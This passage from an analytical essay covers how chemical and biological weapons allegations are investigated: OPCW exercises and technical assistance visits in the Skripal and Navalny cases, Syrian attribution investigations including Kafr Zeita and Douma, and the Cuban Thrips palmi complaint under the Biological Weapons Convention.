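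More recent training has concentrated on individual skills. In 2023 the OPCW reported that money, staff shortages and competing missions had affected its planned exercises. In 2024 it reported that it had held no exercises in the previous year to test its response to a challenge request, and that it planned table-top exercises for that autumn. Its 2025 update lists a workshop for 16 people in December 2024, a negotiation course for 18 inspectors and the live-agent training in Slovakia, but no table-top exercise. None of the three updates describes a full mock inspection on the scale of Wassenaar. By comparison, the CTBTO, which is preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, planned for about 250 staff and national experts to take part in a mock inspection in 2026, according to its *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*.

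### The observer in the small room

The requesting state's observer is there to confirm that the inspectors are fair and thorough. The observer can make recommendations, and the inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. The observer may also contact the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection and has weaker duties of confidentiality than the inspectors, which gives the inspected state some reason to worry. The inspected state is normally expected to accept the observer, but it can refuse, and the final report must then record the refusal. If it accepts, it still decides how much of the site the observer sees.

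In one British exercise, the person playing the observer was told to collect intelligence and given a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused them of hiding essential information. Confining the observer had protected the hosts' secrets but given the requesting state a good story for the press. The workshop concluded that a host should let the observer see enough to vouch for the inspectors' work.

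Publicity can also favour the inspected state. D.I.R.E. holds daily press briefings at which it calls the inspection frivolous and abusive. The inspection team leader may make limited statements, but only if both D.I.R.E. and the OPCW's director-general approve. The experts wanted every team to include a press adviser.

### What the inspectors bring home

On the last day, the inspectors ask to sample what look like drums of chemical waste. D.I.R.E. refuses and offers them waste water from the treatment plant instead, provided they use blinding software. They find no listed chemicals. After 84 hours they have had some access to every structure but leave with unanswered questions. D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister tells the Executive Council that the inspectors found no credible evidence, and demands compensation for expenses, lost profits and bad publicity.

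The experts thought this kind of result much more likely than the discovery of filled shells. A guilty state would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building that contained such shells, because refusing access would do it less harm than being caught. At most, an inspection could realistically find a "whiff of cordite", such as records that don't match the equipment or a room that the hosts won't open for any stated reason. The final report must also assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, and whether it was enough for them to do their job.

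A refusal is hard to interpret because innocent states have secrets too. Managed access makes a refusal more informative, since it gives an innocent state many ways to answer a question without giving full access. At Chamberlain, inspectors could not tell from the waste water what was in the drums, and D.I.R.E. offered no other way to find out. It could have let them test a drum solely for listed chemicals, with its own officials watching. Its refusal to allow any test of the drums is more suspicious than a refusal to allow an unrestricted one, though it doesn't prove a violation.

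Even with cooperative hosts, an inspection can also fail because the request was too vague for the inspectors to know what to look for. The experts advised the requesting state to explain from the outset that the purpose was to clarify a concern, and that finding no proof would not necessarily mean the inspected state was complying. This advice is honest, but it gives an innocent state less to gain from admitting inspectors, since it could cooperate fully and still not clear its name.

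## Technical assistance visits: the Skripal and Navalny poisonings

The host country requests a technical assistance visit, so the inspectors are not unwelcome there, as they were at Chamberlain. The Executive Council does not vote on the request, and there is no perimeter to negotiate.

The legal basis for technical assistance visits is Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It makes the Technical Secretariat responsible for providing members with technical assistance and technical evaluation, including evaluation of "scheduled and unscheduled chemicals" (those on the treaty's lists and those that are not). The provision does not mention poisonings or accusations, but since 2018 governments have used it for some of the most serious accusations in the treaty's history.

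### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent put three people in hospital in the English city of Salisbury: Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, his daughter Yulia, and a police officer, Nicholas Bailey. The military laboratory at Porton Down identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. On 12 March the British government publicly accused Russia. It then asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently, using samples collected by the OPCW's own experts.

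An advance team arrived on 19 March, and the full team worked from 21 to 23 March. The experts checked the three patients' identity documents, took their blood, and collected samples at places where traces of the agent might remain. They also asked for portions of the samples British officials had taken, to check the British analysis.

The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) describes how the samples were handled. The team sealed them and brought them to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff split each one in front of a British expert, who received a portion. The OPCW then sent the environmental samples to two designated laboratories and the blood to two others, without telling its members which ones it had chosen. The two laboratories testing each type of sample had to agree, and the British could repeat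 the tests if they doubted the result.

The British government told the Council in *OPCW Executive Council meeting* (April 2018) that all four laboratories had found the nerve agent. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published on 12 April, confirmed the British identification and said the chemical was of high purity. The public summary leaves out the chemical's name. The full report, which the OPCW circulated to all members, including Russia, as a classified document, gives the name and structure.

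The OPCW did not name a culprit. British officials argued that the agent's high purity pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory, which is a reason to suspect a government but doesn't identify which one. Porton Down's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, had already said on television that his laboratory could not tell which country had made the agent. The case against Russia therefore had to rest largely on evidence from outside the laboratory.

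A second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury, showed another limit of chemical analysis. Charles Rowley and Dawn Sturgess fell ill on 30 June 2018, and Sturgess died. OPCW experts took blood from Rowley in July and collected tissue samples at Sturgess's post-mortem with her family's consent. They returned on 13 August to sample a small bottle that police had seized from Rowley's house. It contained the same nerve agent as in Salisbury, at 97 to 98 per cent purity.

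Chemists can sometimes tell whether two samples of a chemical came from the same batch by comparing their impurities, which vary with how the chemical was made. The OPCW's second 2018 summary concludes that the impurities could not show whether the nerve agent in the Salisbury samples came from the same batch as that in the bottle, because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to damp outdoors and nobody knew how the bottle had been stored.

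### Russia's proposal for a joint investigation

Russia called a special meeting of the Executive Council for 4 April 2018, before the laboratories had finished their work. It sent Georgy Kalamanov, a deputy trade minister, and Igor Rybalchenko, a chemist advising the defence ministry. Their speeches, published as *Statement by G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov and Rybalchenko, 2018), raised a scientific objection and several procedural ones.

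Rybalchenko argued that Novichoks were no longer a Russian secret. An American handbook had printed the structures of 58 compounds under that name in 2007, and a former Soviet scientist, Vil Mirzayanov, published five different structures the next year. Researchers in the United States, the Czech Republic, Iran and elsewhere had since written about such compounds. He said any well-equipped modern laboratory could make them, so no chemical marker could prove where the Salisbury agent came from. This is a fair objection to naming a culprit from the chemistry alone, but it does not cast doubt on the OPCW's ability to identify the chemical.

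Kalamanov complained that Britain had summoned the Russian ambassador and given Russia 24 hours to admit its guilt, instead of using the clarification procedures in Article IX. He also said that the Convention did not allow a state to have the Secretariat check the state's own findings, and that the Secretariat was telling the Council nothing about what its team had done. Russia would accept the results of an investigation only with "the mandatory participation of the Russian side".

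Russia's legal complaint looks weak. Evaluating an unlisted chemical for a member is close to what paragraph 38(e) describes, and Russia relied on the same paragraph in 2025 when it wanted a visit of its own. Its complaint about being shut out is stronger. The accused state sees a draft of the report after a challenge inspection, whereas the report of a technical assistance visit goes to the host, which decides whether other members may read it. Britain shared the Salisbury report by choice.

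Russia's draft decision asked the two countries to investigate together, with the director-general's help. Kalamanov also offered a wider team with experts from other interested states. If an accused state's participation were compulsory, a guilty state could delay the work, or later reject the result because its own experts had not agreed to it.

The Council rejected the draft. Six members voted for it, 15 voted against and 17 abstained, while two were absent and one was not entitled to vote, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*. China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran supported Russia, a source told Reuters in a report carried by The Moscow Times (2018). The draft needed 28 votes because decisions of substance require two thirds of all Council members, not just of those voting (Trapp). The British government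 called the result a robust defeat. The draft fell 22 votes short, although more members abstained than voted against it.

The confidentiality of the testing became a problem when Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly described what he said were a Swiss laboratory's results. According to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018), the laboratory replied that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything. On 18 April, the OPCW's director-general sharply criticised the disclosure. Keeping the laboratories' names secret protects them from political pressure, but it also prevented this one from responding to a minister's claims about its work.

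The Salisbury poisoning led the treaty's members to agree in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. The change took effect on 7 June 2020.

### Navalny in Berlin

On 20 August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. The plane made an emergency landing in Omsk, where he spent two days in hospital before being evacuated to the Charité hospital in Berlin. On 4 September, Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance.

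The team reached Germany the next day, and the day after that its members watched hospital staff take Navalny's blood and urine. The German authorities had limited the mission to these samples and gave the team no other information, so it couldn't examine his belongings or retrace his movements. Germany also decided when testing would begin, because the OPCW's laboratory sent the samples to two designated laboratories only after a further German request on 11 September.

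The OPCW reported on 6 October, in its *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), that Navalny had been exposed to a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the nerves need to work. Its traces resembled chemicals in two of the Novichok entries that members had just added to Schedule 1, but the inhibitor itself was not on any schedule.

That did not make it legal, since the Convention bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose, whether or not it lists them. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains that listing a chemical only adds duties, such as declaring and destroying stocks of it. The finding showed how easily a poisoner can use a toxic chemical that is not listed, which is a good argument for the general ban. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) later counted five separate tests that had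 found a substance related to the Novichok group.

In October 2020 Russia also asked the OPCW Secretariat to consider sending a team of experts to Russia. According to the OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*, the director-general, Fernando Arias, replied that a team could leave at short notice if Russia met the necessary legal requirements and Navalny consented to the team's access to his medical file and to the samples held by Russia. The OPCW had also obtained his consent in Berlin. Russia and the OPCW exchanged letters until March 2021, but the conditions were not met and no team went.

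A visit on these terms would have put OPCW experts inside the suspected country, but it would have been much weaker than a challenge inspection because Russia, like Germany, could have limited what they saw. They might have learned something from the Omsk samples, but not whether Russia had a secret stock of nerve agent.

### The exchange of questions in 2021

With no visit to Russia taking place, governments tried asking questions instead. Russia had done this first, invoking Article IX, paragraph 2, in September 2020 to demand that Germany provide all its information on the Navalny case within ten days, as Interfax reported in *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

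On 5 October 2021, 45 members used the same paragraph to question Russia. They submitted four questions through the Secretariat, asking for details of what Russia had done to investigate the use of a chemical weapon on its territory, and requested that the Secretariat circulate the questions to every member. The group included states from all regions, which made it harder to present the matter as a dispute between Russia and the West.

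Russia replied two days later and sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, which all answered on 18 October. According to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021), France said it was up to Russia to open a credible inquiry into a crime committed on Russian soil against a Russian citizen. Sweden said it had acted at Germany's request and referred questions about the chemical's formula to Berlin.

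Neither side accepted the other's answers. Russia (2021) called the four replies "bereft of substance", while the United Kingdom (2021) told the OPCW's annual conference that Russia had "made no attempt to answer" the four questions. Both appealed to the treaty's standard for a sufficient answer, but under paragraph 2 no third party judges whether an answer meets it.

Meier and Kelle (2021) thought that Western governments, which also wanted the Convention to keep working, faced a dilemma with only bad options left. The questions put Russia's refusal to explain itself on the record but produced no new facts about the poisoning, and Russia could point to four Western replies that it found equally empty. The 45 states could have taken their questions to the Executive Council, but five European governments used that route only in 2026, after Navalny's death.

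### Epibatidine

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and Russia said he died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) attributes the finding to national laboratories. The laboratories' samples had been smuggled out of Russia, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026).

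The evidence for the second poisoning differs in kind from the evidence for the first. In Berlin, OPCW experts checked the patient's identity, watched the sampling and kept the samples in their custody. In 2026, five governments vouched for samples whose early history outsiders could not check. They found the same toxin, and an innocent explanation for its presence is hard to think of. Still, a sceptical government would have to trust the accusers' laboratories to accept the result.

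After identifying the substance, the five governments said poisoning was "highly likely" to be the cause of death, given the toxin's strength and the reported symptoms. In attributing the poisoning to Russia, they said it had the means, motive and opportunity because Navalny died in Russian custody. The circumstantial evidence is stronger than in the Salisbury case because the state controlled who could reach Navalny.

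The toxin's origin is less informative. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias explained that chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s, while looking for new painkillers, but gave up because it was too dangerous. It is more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. Because it can be synthesized, the toxin need not have come from a frog, and the fact that it does not occur naturally in Russia mainly rules out accidental exposure.

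The governments took the matter to the OPCW on the day of their announcement. Arias replied on 2 March that poisoning someone with a toxin falls under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether the toxin comes from an animal or a laboratory, and that the Biological Weapons Convention could also apply. The OPCW did not test the samples or investigate the death.

Russia rejected the accusation as "absurd insinuations" and said it was ready for an expert discussion based on facts, Meduza reported in *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). The joint request of 5 March 2026, which the Council forwarded to Russia under Article IX, concerned Navalny's death. Germany (2026) told the Council that the poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian weapons programme, besides Novichok. A single dose of a chemical known to researchers for decades is weak evidence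 for a whole programme, though Germany may be right. After hearing both sides, the Council kept the matter on its agenda.

Governments then acted outside the OPCW. On 3 July the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians whom it linked to the development of chemical weapons, epibatidine in particular. The Ukrainian Center for Investigative Journalism's *EU imposes sanctions on six Russians involved in Navalny's death* (2026) describes them as military scientists and researchers. Russia has meanwhile lost influence inside the organisation. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Council, according to the news agency UNN's *Russia fails to join the OPCW Executive Council for the fourth time running* (2026). It can still speak there as an observer but cannot vote.

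### Tear gas in Ukraine

Since 2024 the OPCW has made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine, all at Ukraine's request. The reports confirm that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a common tear gas. Police may use CS against rioters, but the Convention forbids the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare.

That makes the origin of a sample very important. In Salisbury, the OPCW's team collected its own samples. In Ukraine, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*, the visits confirmed riot control agents in samples that Ukraine had provided. Sending experts into trenches under fire would be hard to justify, but Russia can easily object to findings that rely on Ukraine's samples.

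Readers also tend to infer more from the results than the OPCW reported. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in a policy brief on the Convention that the visits had confirmed Russia's continuing use of riot control agents (FDD 2025). Arias told the Council only that they had confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas. The OPCW has not said who fired it. Russia is the obvious suspect when tear gas lands in Ukrainian trenches, but both sides accuse each other.

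The OPCW Secretariat currently has no mandate to identify those responsible for chemical attacks outside Syria. Arias explained that the 2018 decision on attribution covers only Syria, and that members would have to decide case by case for any other country. Until they do, the Secretariat may only lend expertise to a state investigating a possible attack on its own territory. Ukraine has called for a mechanism to identify the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors of attacks.

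Russia also requested a visit, on 7 July 2025, and in March 2026 the Secretariat was still discussing "legal and technical aspects" with Russian diplomats. The location is one likely difficulty. Russia has accused Ukraine of firing munitions filled with chloropicrin, a choking agent, in the Donetsk region, and sending experts to occupied land at Russia's invitation could look like recognition of Russian rule there. Fenin (2026) reported in *Следствие везли*, an article in the newspaper Izvestia, that by November 2026 Moscow was hoping for a visit in 2027.

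### Speed, consent and the other side of the border

A technical assistance visit is very quick when the host cooperates. OPCW experts had Navalny's blood two days after Germany's request, and the public summary appeared 32 days after the request. In a challenge inspection, waiting at the site perimeter can alone take most of a week. Such a delay is a bigger problem at a site where someone may be removing evidence than it is for blood testing, since samples taken more than two weeks after the Salisbury attack still showed exposure.

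A technical assistance visit needs no Council vote, which may be an even greater advantage. If Britain had needed the Council's approval under the ordinary two-thirds rule, it would have had to win 28 votes. Only 15 members voted against Russia's alternative in April 2018. Some of the 17 that abstained might have supported a simple request for laboratory tests, but Britain would have needed 13 of them. As it was, the team had collected its samples before the Council met.

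The drawback of relying on the host's consent is that the host also controls the scope of the work. Germany's original request to the OPCW remained classified until August 2021, almost a year after the visit. Such limits help an accused government argue that its accuser selected the evidence, though a host may have good reasons for them, such as protecting a patient's privacy or a police investigation.

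The greater limitation of technical assistance visits is that they do not give inspectors access to the accused state. Inspectors on such a visit can establish that someone used a nerve agent in Salisbury, but not whether Russia has a laboratory that makes it, which is the larger breach that Britain and Germany alleged. Only a challenge inspection could have taken OPCW inspectors to such a site against Russia's wishes, and no state requested one. Journalists from The Insider and Bellingcat implicated Russian security officers in the 2020 attack on Navalny, which the OPCW did not do.

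The OPCW can take samples on a technical assistance visit only if the evidence is in a country willing to invite it. Germany could do so in 2020 because Russia had allowed Navalny to leave for Berlin with traces of the poison still in his blood. When he died in a Russian prison in 2024, only Russia could have invited the OPCW to take samples there.

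## Missions created for one conflict: chemical weapons in Syria

In Syria, too, the government that controlled much of the evidence was the main suspect. A UN mission confirmed that sarin was used in an attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, shortly before Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. When reports of attacks continued, members of the convention could have requested a challenge inspection but never did. Instead, governments created three investigative bodies for Syria alone.

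### Whether, but not who

The OPCW Fact-Finding Mission began work in 2014, after reports that helicopters were dropping chlorine on villages. The OPCW's director-general and the Syrian government set its terms of reference in letters they exchanged that May, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 19 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). The mission could establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who. That limit probably made it easier for Syria to agree.

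The sites were dangerous to visit even with Syria's consent. In May 2014 attackers hit the mission's convoy with a bomb and gunfire near the town of Kafr Zeita. After that the inspectors often had to interview witnesses away from the sites and rely on samples that other people had collected.

The mission also examined complaints from the Syrian government. Syria reported that nine of its soldiers had needed hospital treatment after two gas attacks in Hama province in 2017. The inspectors visited the hospitals, but nobody could give them samples from the soldiers or photographs of the munitions. Syria said it had stored some of the soldiers' uniforms at a research centre, where an air strike destroyed them. With little to test, the mission concluded in 2024 that it did not have enough information to find that anyone had used chemical weapons.

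### A mandate with an expiry date

In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for at least three chlorine attacks by helicopter, in Talmenes in 2014 and in Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015. It also blamed the Islamic State for attacks with sulfur mustard, a blister agent. In October 2017 it held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

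By then Russia had vetoed an extension of the mandate. It cast further vetoes in November, and the mandate expired. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft had supposedly flown. These were real weaknesses in the investigation, but ending it did not fix them.

Russia was able to end the body by vetoing its renewal because the Security Council had created it with an expiry date. Without that date, Russia would have needed nine votes to close it, and any other permanent member could have vetoed the attempt.

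### Attribution by majority vote

Governments that wanted attribution to continue turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. As Trapp explains, the Conference first seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. This rule also helped those governments because abstentions don't count, unlike in the Executive Council. The June 2018 decision passed with 77 per cent of the votes cast.

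The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It investigates attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed or judged likely and that the Joint Investigative Mechanism did not report on. It also passes its files to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which it defines as a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard. It is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that many criminal courts require, so a well-supported finding can still be insufficient for a criminal conviction.

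Assad's government never let the team into Syria. While investigating a 2018 attack on the town of Saraqib, the team asked for flight logs and access to pilots but received no reply, according to the OPCW (2021). Syria had earlier claimed that rescue workers and a jihadist group, the al-Nusra Front, had staged the attack. The team investigated this claim and found no concrete evidence for it. It also heard that the commander of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian army unit, had requested chlorine bombs for the attack. It could not corroborate this and left it out of its reasoning.

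The team has published five reports. Al-Bab (2020) quotes the casualty figures from the first.

| Attack | Report | Chemical | Responsible, in the team's view | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lataminah, three attacks in March 2017 | April 2020 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian Air Force | At least 16, 30 and 60 people affected |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | April 2021 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force | 12 named people affected |
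| Douma, 7 April 2018 | January 2023 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force | 43 named people killed |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | February 2024 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | At least 11 named people affected |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | January 2026 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force | 35 named people injured |

The team did not blame the government for every attack. In the Marea case, the OPCW (2024) traced the mustard shells to artillery in territory held by the Islamic State, and found that no one else had the means, motive and capability to fire them.

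### One cylinder, followed to an airbase

On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder used as a weapon landed at Kafr Zeita near the ventilation openings of a cave system, about 300 metres from a hospital. The Fact-Finding Mission received the cylinder in April 2017. Other people had held it for the six months in between, so the team had to consider whether someone had planted or altered it.

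The team tested several explanations (OPCW, 2026). An aircraft might have dropped the cylinder, or someone might have delivered the gas in another way. Someone might also have released a chemical and planted a used cylinder to mislead investigators, or planted an empty one and filmed people pretending to choke.

The team took 12 samples from the cylinder. The rust on its neck contained seven times as much chloride as the rust on its body. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the yellow paint was 21 times as concentrated at the neck. Both results are consistent with liquefied chlorine having poured out of the top.

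The colour of the brass valve helped to date the release. Chlorine gas draws the zinc out of brass and leaves red-brown copper, which other corrosion soon covers. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show the red-brown colour, so the gas had escaped recently. This is strong evidence against the theory that someone planted a cylinder from an old attack. It also strengthens the earlier finding on Saraqib, where photographs of a valve show the same colour change.

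A ballistics expert then worked out from the dents that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second, almost at a right angle. The valley is only 20 to 30 metres deep, and a cylinder pushed off a 30-metre cliff would land at about 24 metres per second. Tests found no sign that anyone had used explosives to fake the damage.

Another expert simulated more than 40,000 drops. The results left three possibilities: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550 metres, or a plane at no more than 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and none of the flight paths witnesses described fitted a plane.

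The opposition had no crewed aircraft. The team examined 13 airbases within range, six of them in opposition hands. Of the remaining seven, it ruled out Aleppo's airport as unsuitable, and satellite images showed the right type of helicopter, the Mi-8/17, at only four of the other six. Witnesses, including at least five spotters who watched the sky to warn people of air raids, pointed to Hama Airbase. According to witnesses and documents, the Tiger Forces controlled several of the helicopters there.

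The weakest step in the team's reasoning is attributing the helicopter to Syria. Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria in 2016 and shared control of the airspace over the town. The team attributed the flight to Syria partly because it had no information pointing to anyone else, and partly because the attack fitted a pattern of Syrian attacks. This inference seems reasonable, but it is less secure than the conclusions based on physical evidence. The team also could not establish who had ordered the attack, or authenticate recordings said to be of the pilot talking to flight control.

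The team's best argument against staging is that the cylinder had been fitted into a metal cradle with three fins, a design that nobody had documented before but that Syrian forces later used repeatedly. A forger would more likely have copied a weapon that the government was already known to use.

### The Douma dispute

Forty-three people died in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. OPCW inspectors reached the site two weeks later, and in March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine. The Investigation and Identification Team concluded in 2023 that at least one Tiger Forces helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on two apartment buildings (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*).

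Russia and Syria maintained that the attack was staged. In April 2018 Russia brought people from Douma to The Hague, where they said they had seen no victims of a chemical attack. Syria's foreign ministry said the 2023 report contained no evidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Western Countries Pledge to 'Hold Accountable' Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria*.

Both governments had an obvious interest in the outcome, but some of the criticism came from inside the OPCW. Ian Henderson, an engineer and inspector, concluded in an assessment, later leaked, that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another inspector, Brendan Whelan, had drafted the mission's first report, which included the opinion of German toxicologists who doubted that chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms. *‘Highly Protected’*, an article on Transcend Media Service,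 a site sympathetic to the dissenters, accuses senior officials of trying to replace Whelan's draft with a doctored version. It also says the final report did not mention that the mission had consulted the toxicologists.

The director-general, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. He said that Henderson had never been a member of the mission and that Whelan had left before it did most of its work. He also said that both men had incomplete information and had breached their duty of confidentiality. He stood by the mission's conclusions. The two men disputed his account of their roles.

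The 2023 report addressed the technical objections. The team concluded that the cylinder on one roof had quickly filled the building below with very high concentrations of chlorine, which could explain why people collapsed and died so fast. Its new modelling of the impacts also supported the view that the cylinders were dropped from the air.

The case for a chlorine attack from the air is now much stronger than the case for staging, particularly since the team has found similar weapons at other sites. But the dissenters had a fair complaint about openness. The OPCW could have published the toxicologists' opinion in 2019, along with its reasons for setting it aside. Because it did not, critics could present an ordinary scientific disagreement as a cover-up.

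Investigators can no longer run the tests used in the Kafr Zeita case on the Douma cylinders. Syria kept the cylinders, moved them despite the OPCW's instructions, and reported in 2021 that an attack on a military site had destroyed them.

### Ninety days to comply

The team's first report led to the strongest penalty the OPCW has imposed. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Lataminah attacks and its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. France then proposed a further decision, which the UK government's *96th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* urged all members to support.

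Syria dismissed the Saraqib report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. A week later, on 21 April 2021, the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. Assad's government still did not admit the team.

The Conference had made the return of these rights depend on all three measures. After Assad's fall it relaxed that condition, and in November 2025 it authorised the Council to restore the rights in light of "any progress made". Syria had not completed any of the measures by late May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), but it regained its rights in July. The change rewarded cooperation by a new government, though members specified that it set no precedent.

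### What inspectors have seen since December 2024

No member of the Investigation and Identification Team had entered Syria until February 2025, when one went with the director-general. The new president promised full access, and in September officials gave the team documents for the Kafr Zeita investigation. Security and logistical problems still kept the team from visiting the town, but it did not expect to find much there after nine years.

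Other OPCW staff have been looking for what Assad's government hid. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 sites, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They found chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. Some of the undeclared rockets they discovered that month were of the type used at Ghouta, UN News reported. In August inspectors verified that 42 bombs had been destroyed, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

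Despite Syria's cooperation, 19 of the 26 problems that the OPCW had identified in the country's declaration were still unresolved in May. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders also disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had told the OPCW about them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

The discoveries support some earlier findings more than others. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, the human rights advocate Fadel Abdulghany emphasises the discovery of hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had linked to the government's sarin and to the attacks on Ghouta and Lataminah. The hexamine and the bombs strengthen the case that the government carried out those attacks. They add little evidence about chlorine attacks such as the one on Douma, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical. They also do not identify who gave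 the orders, though Abdulghany hopes the thousands of pages of documents found with the weapons will help.

The new authorities have their own interest in the results. President Ahmed al-Sharaa used to lead the al-Nusra Front, which Assad's government accused of staging the Saraqib attack. Abdulghany notes that cooperation also helps Syria seek sanctions relief and reconstruction money. Investigators therefore need to check the documents they receive as carefully as they checked Assad's denials. The Kafr Zeita cylinder is less open to suspicion because the OPCW had held it for more than seven years when the new authorities took power.

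## Consultation and complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention: Cuba 1997 and Russia 2022

The Biological Weapons Convention has nothing comparable to the inspectors, laboratories and budget that the OPCW already had when governments wanted new investigative teams for Syria. Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022 therefore had to take their accusations to meetings of other governments.

### A meeting within sixty days

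In Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving "any problems" with the treaty's aims or application, either directly or through suitable UN procedures. The article does not specify who calls a meeting, how soon it must happen or what the accused state has to do there. At first, governments used it only in private, such as when the United States consulted the Soviet Union about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. These private talks had limited success, according to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

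Members added the missing procedure at their review conferences, which take place about every five years. In 1980 they agreed that any member could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all members. In 1986 they agreed to cooperate with such a meeting and help clarify unresolved matters. They also agreed that any member could request specialised assistance through the UN, which could bring in outside experts without the risk of a Security Council veto.

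The deadlines date from 1991. A member sends its request to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official documents. They must inform all members immediately and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to settle the arrangements. The formal meeting must follow within 60 days of the request. The states that take part share the cost.

These rules make it fairly easy to get a meeting, even when the accused state is a depositary, but they give the meeting no investigators and no right to visit a site.

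Under Article VI, a member that "finds" another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, so the accuser is supposed to have reached a conclusion before it complains. The complaint should include all possible evidence. The Council can then choose to start an investigation, and if it does, every member of the treaty must cooperate. *Cuba BW allegations* (VERTIC, 1997) reproduces the text of the article.

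### The plane and the potato field

On the morning of 21 October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner over Matanzas province, in western Cuba, saw a single-engine plane about 300 metres above them. It seemed to release a white or greyish mist about seven times. The plane was a crop duster that the US State Department used to destroy drug crops. It was flying from Florida to Grand Cayman, on its way to Colombia, and had Cuban permission to cross the island. A Cuban air traffic controller asked the American pilot whether he had a technical problem, and he said no.

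On 18 December, signs of an unfamiliar insect appeared in potato fields on a state farm in the same province. In February a Cuban laboratory identified it as *Thrips palmi*, a pale yellow insect about a millimetre long that sucks the contents out of plant cells. It attacks a wide range of crops, and Cuba had never recorded it.

Cuba presented its case to the UN Secretary-General in a note of 28 April 1997, which the socialist newspaper The Militant reprinted in full (*Cuban Gov't Presents Facts...*, 1997). The note relied mainly on the time and place of the outbreak. The first infested fields lay in the area where Cuban specialists would have expected a substance from the plane to land. From the number of insects on 18 December, the specialists estimated that three or four generations had already bred, which put the insect's arrival at about 21 October. Cuba also argued that the pest should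 have reached the east of the country first, because Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica already had it, but it had appeared more than 600 kilometres further west.

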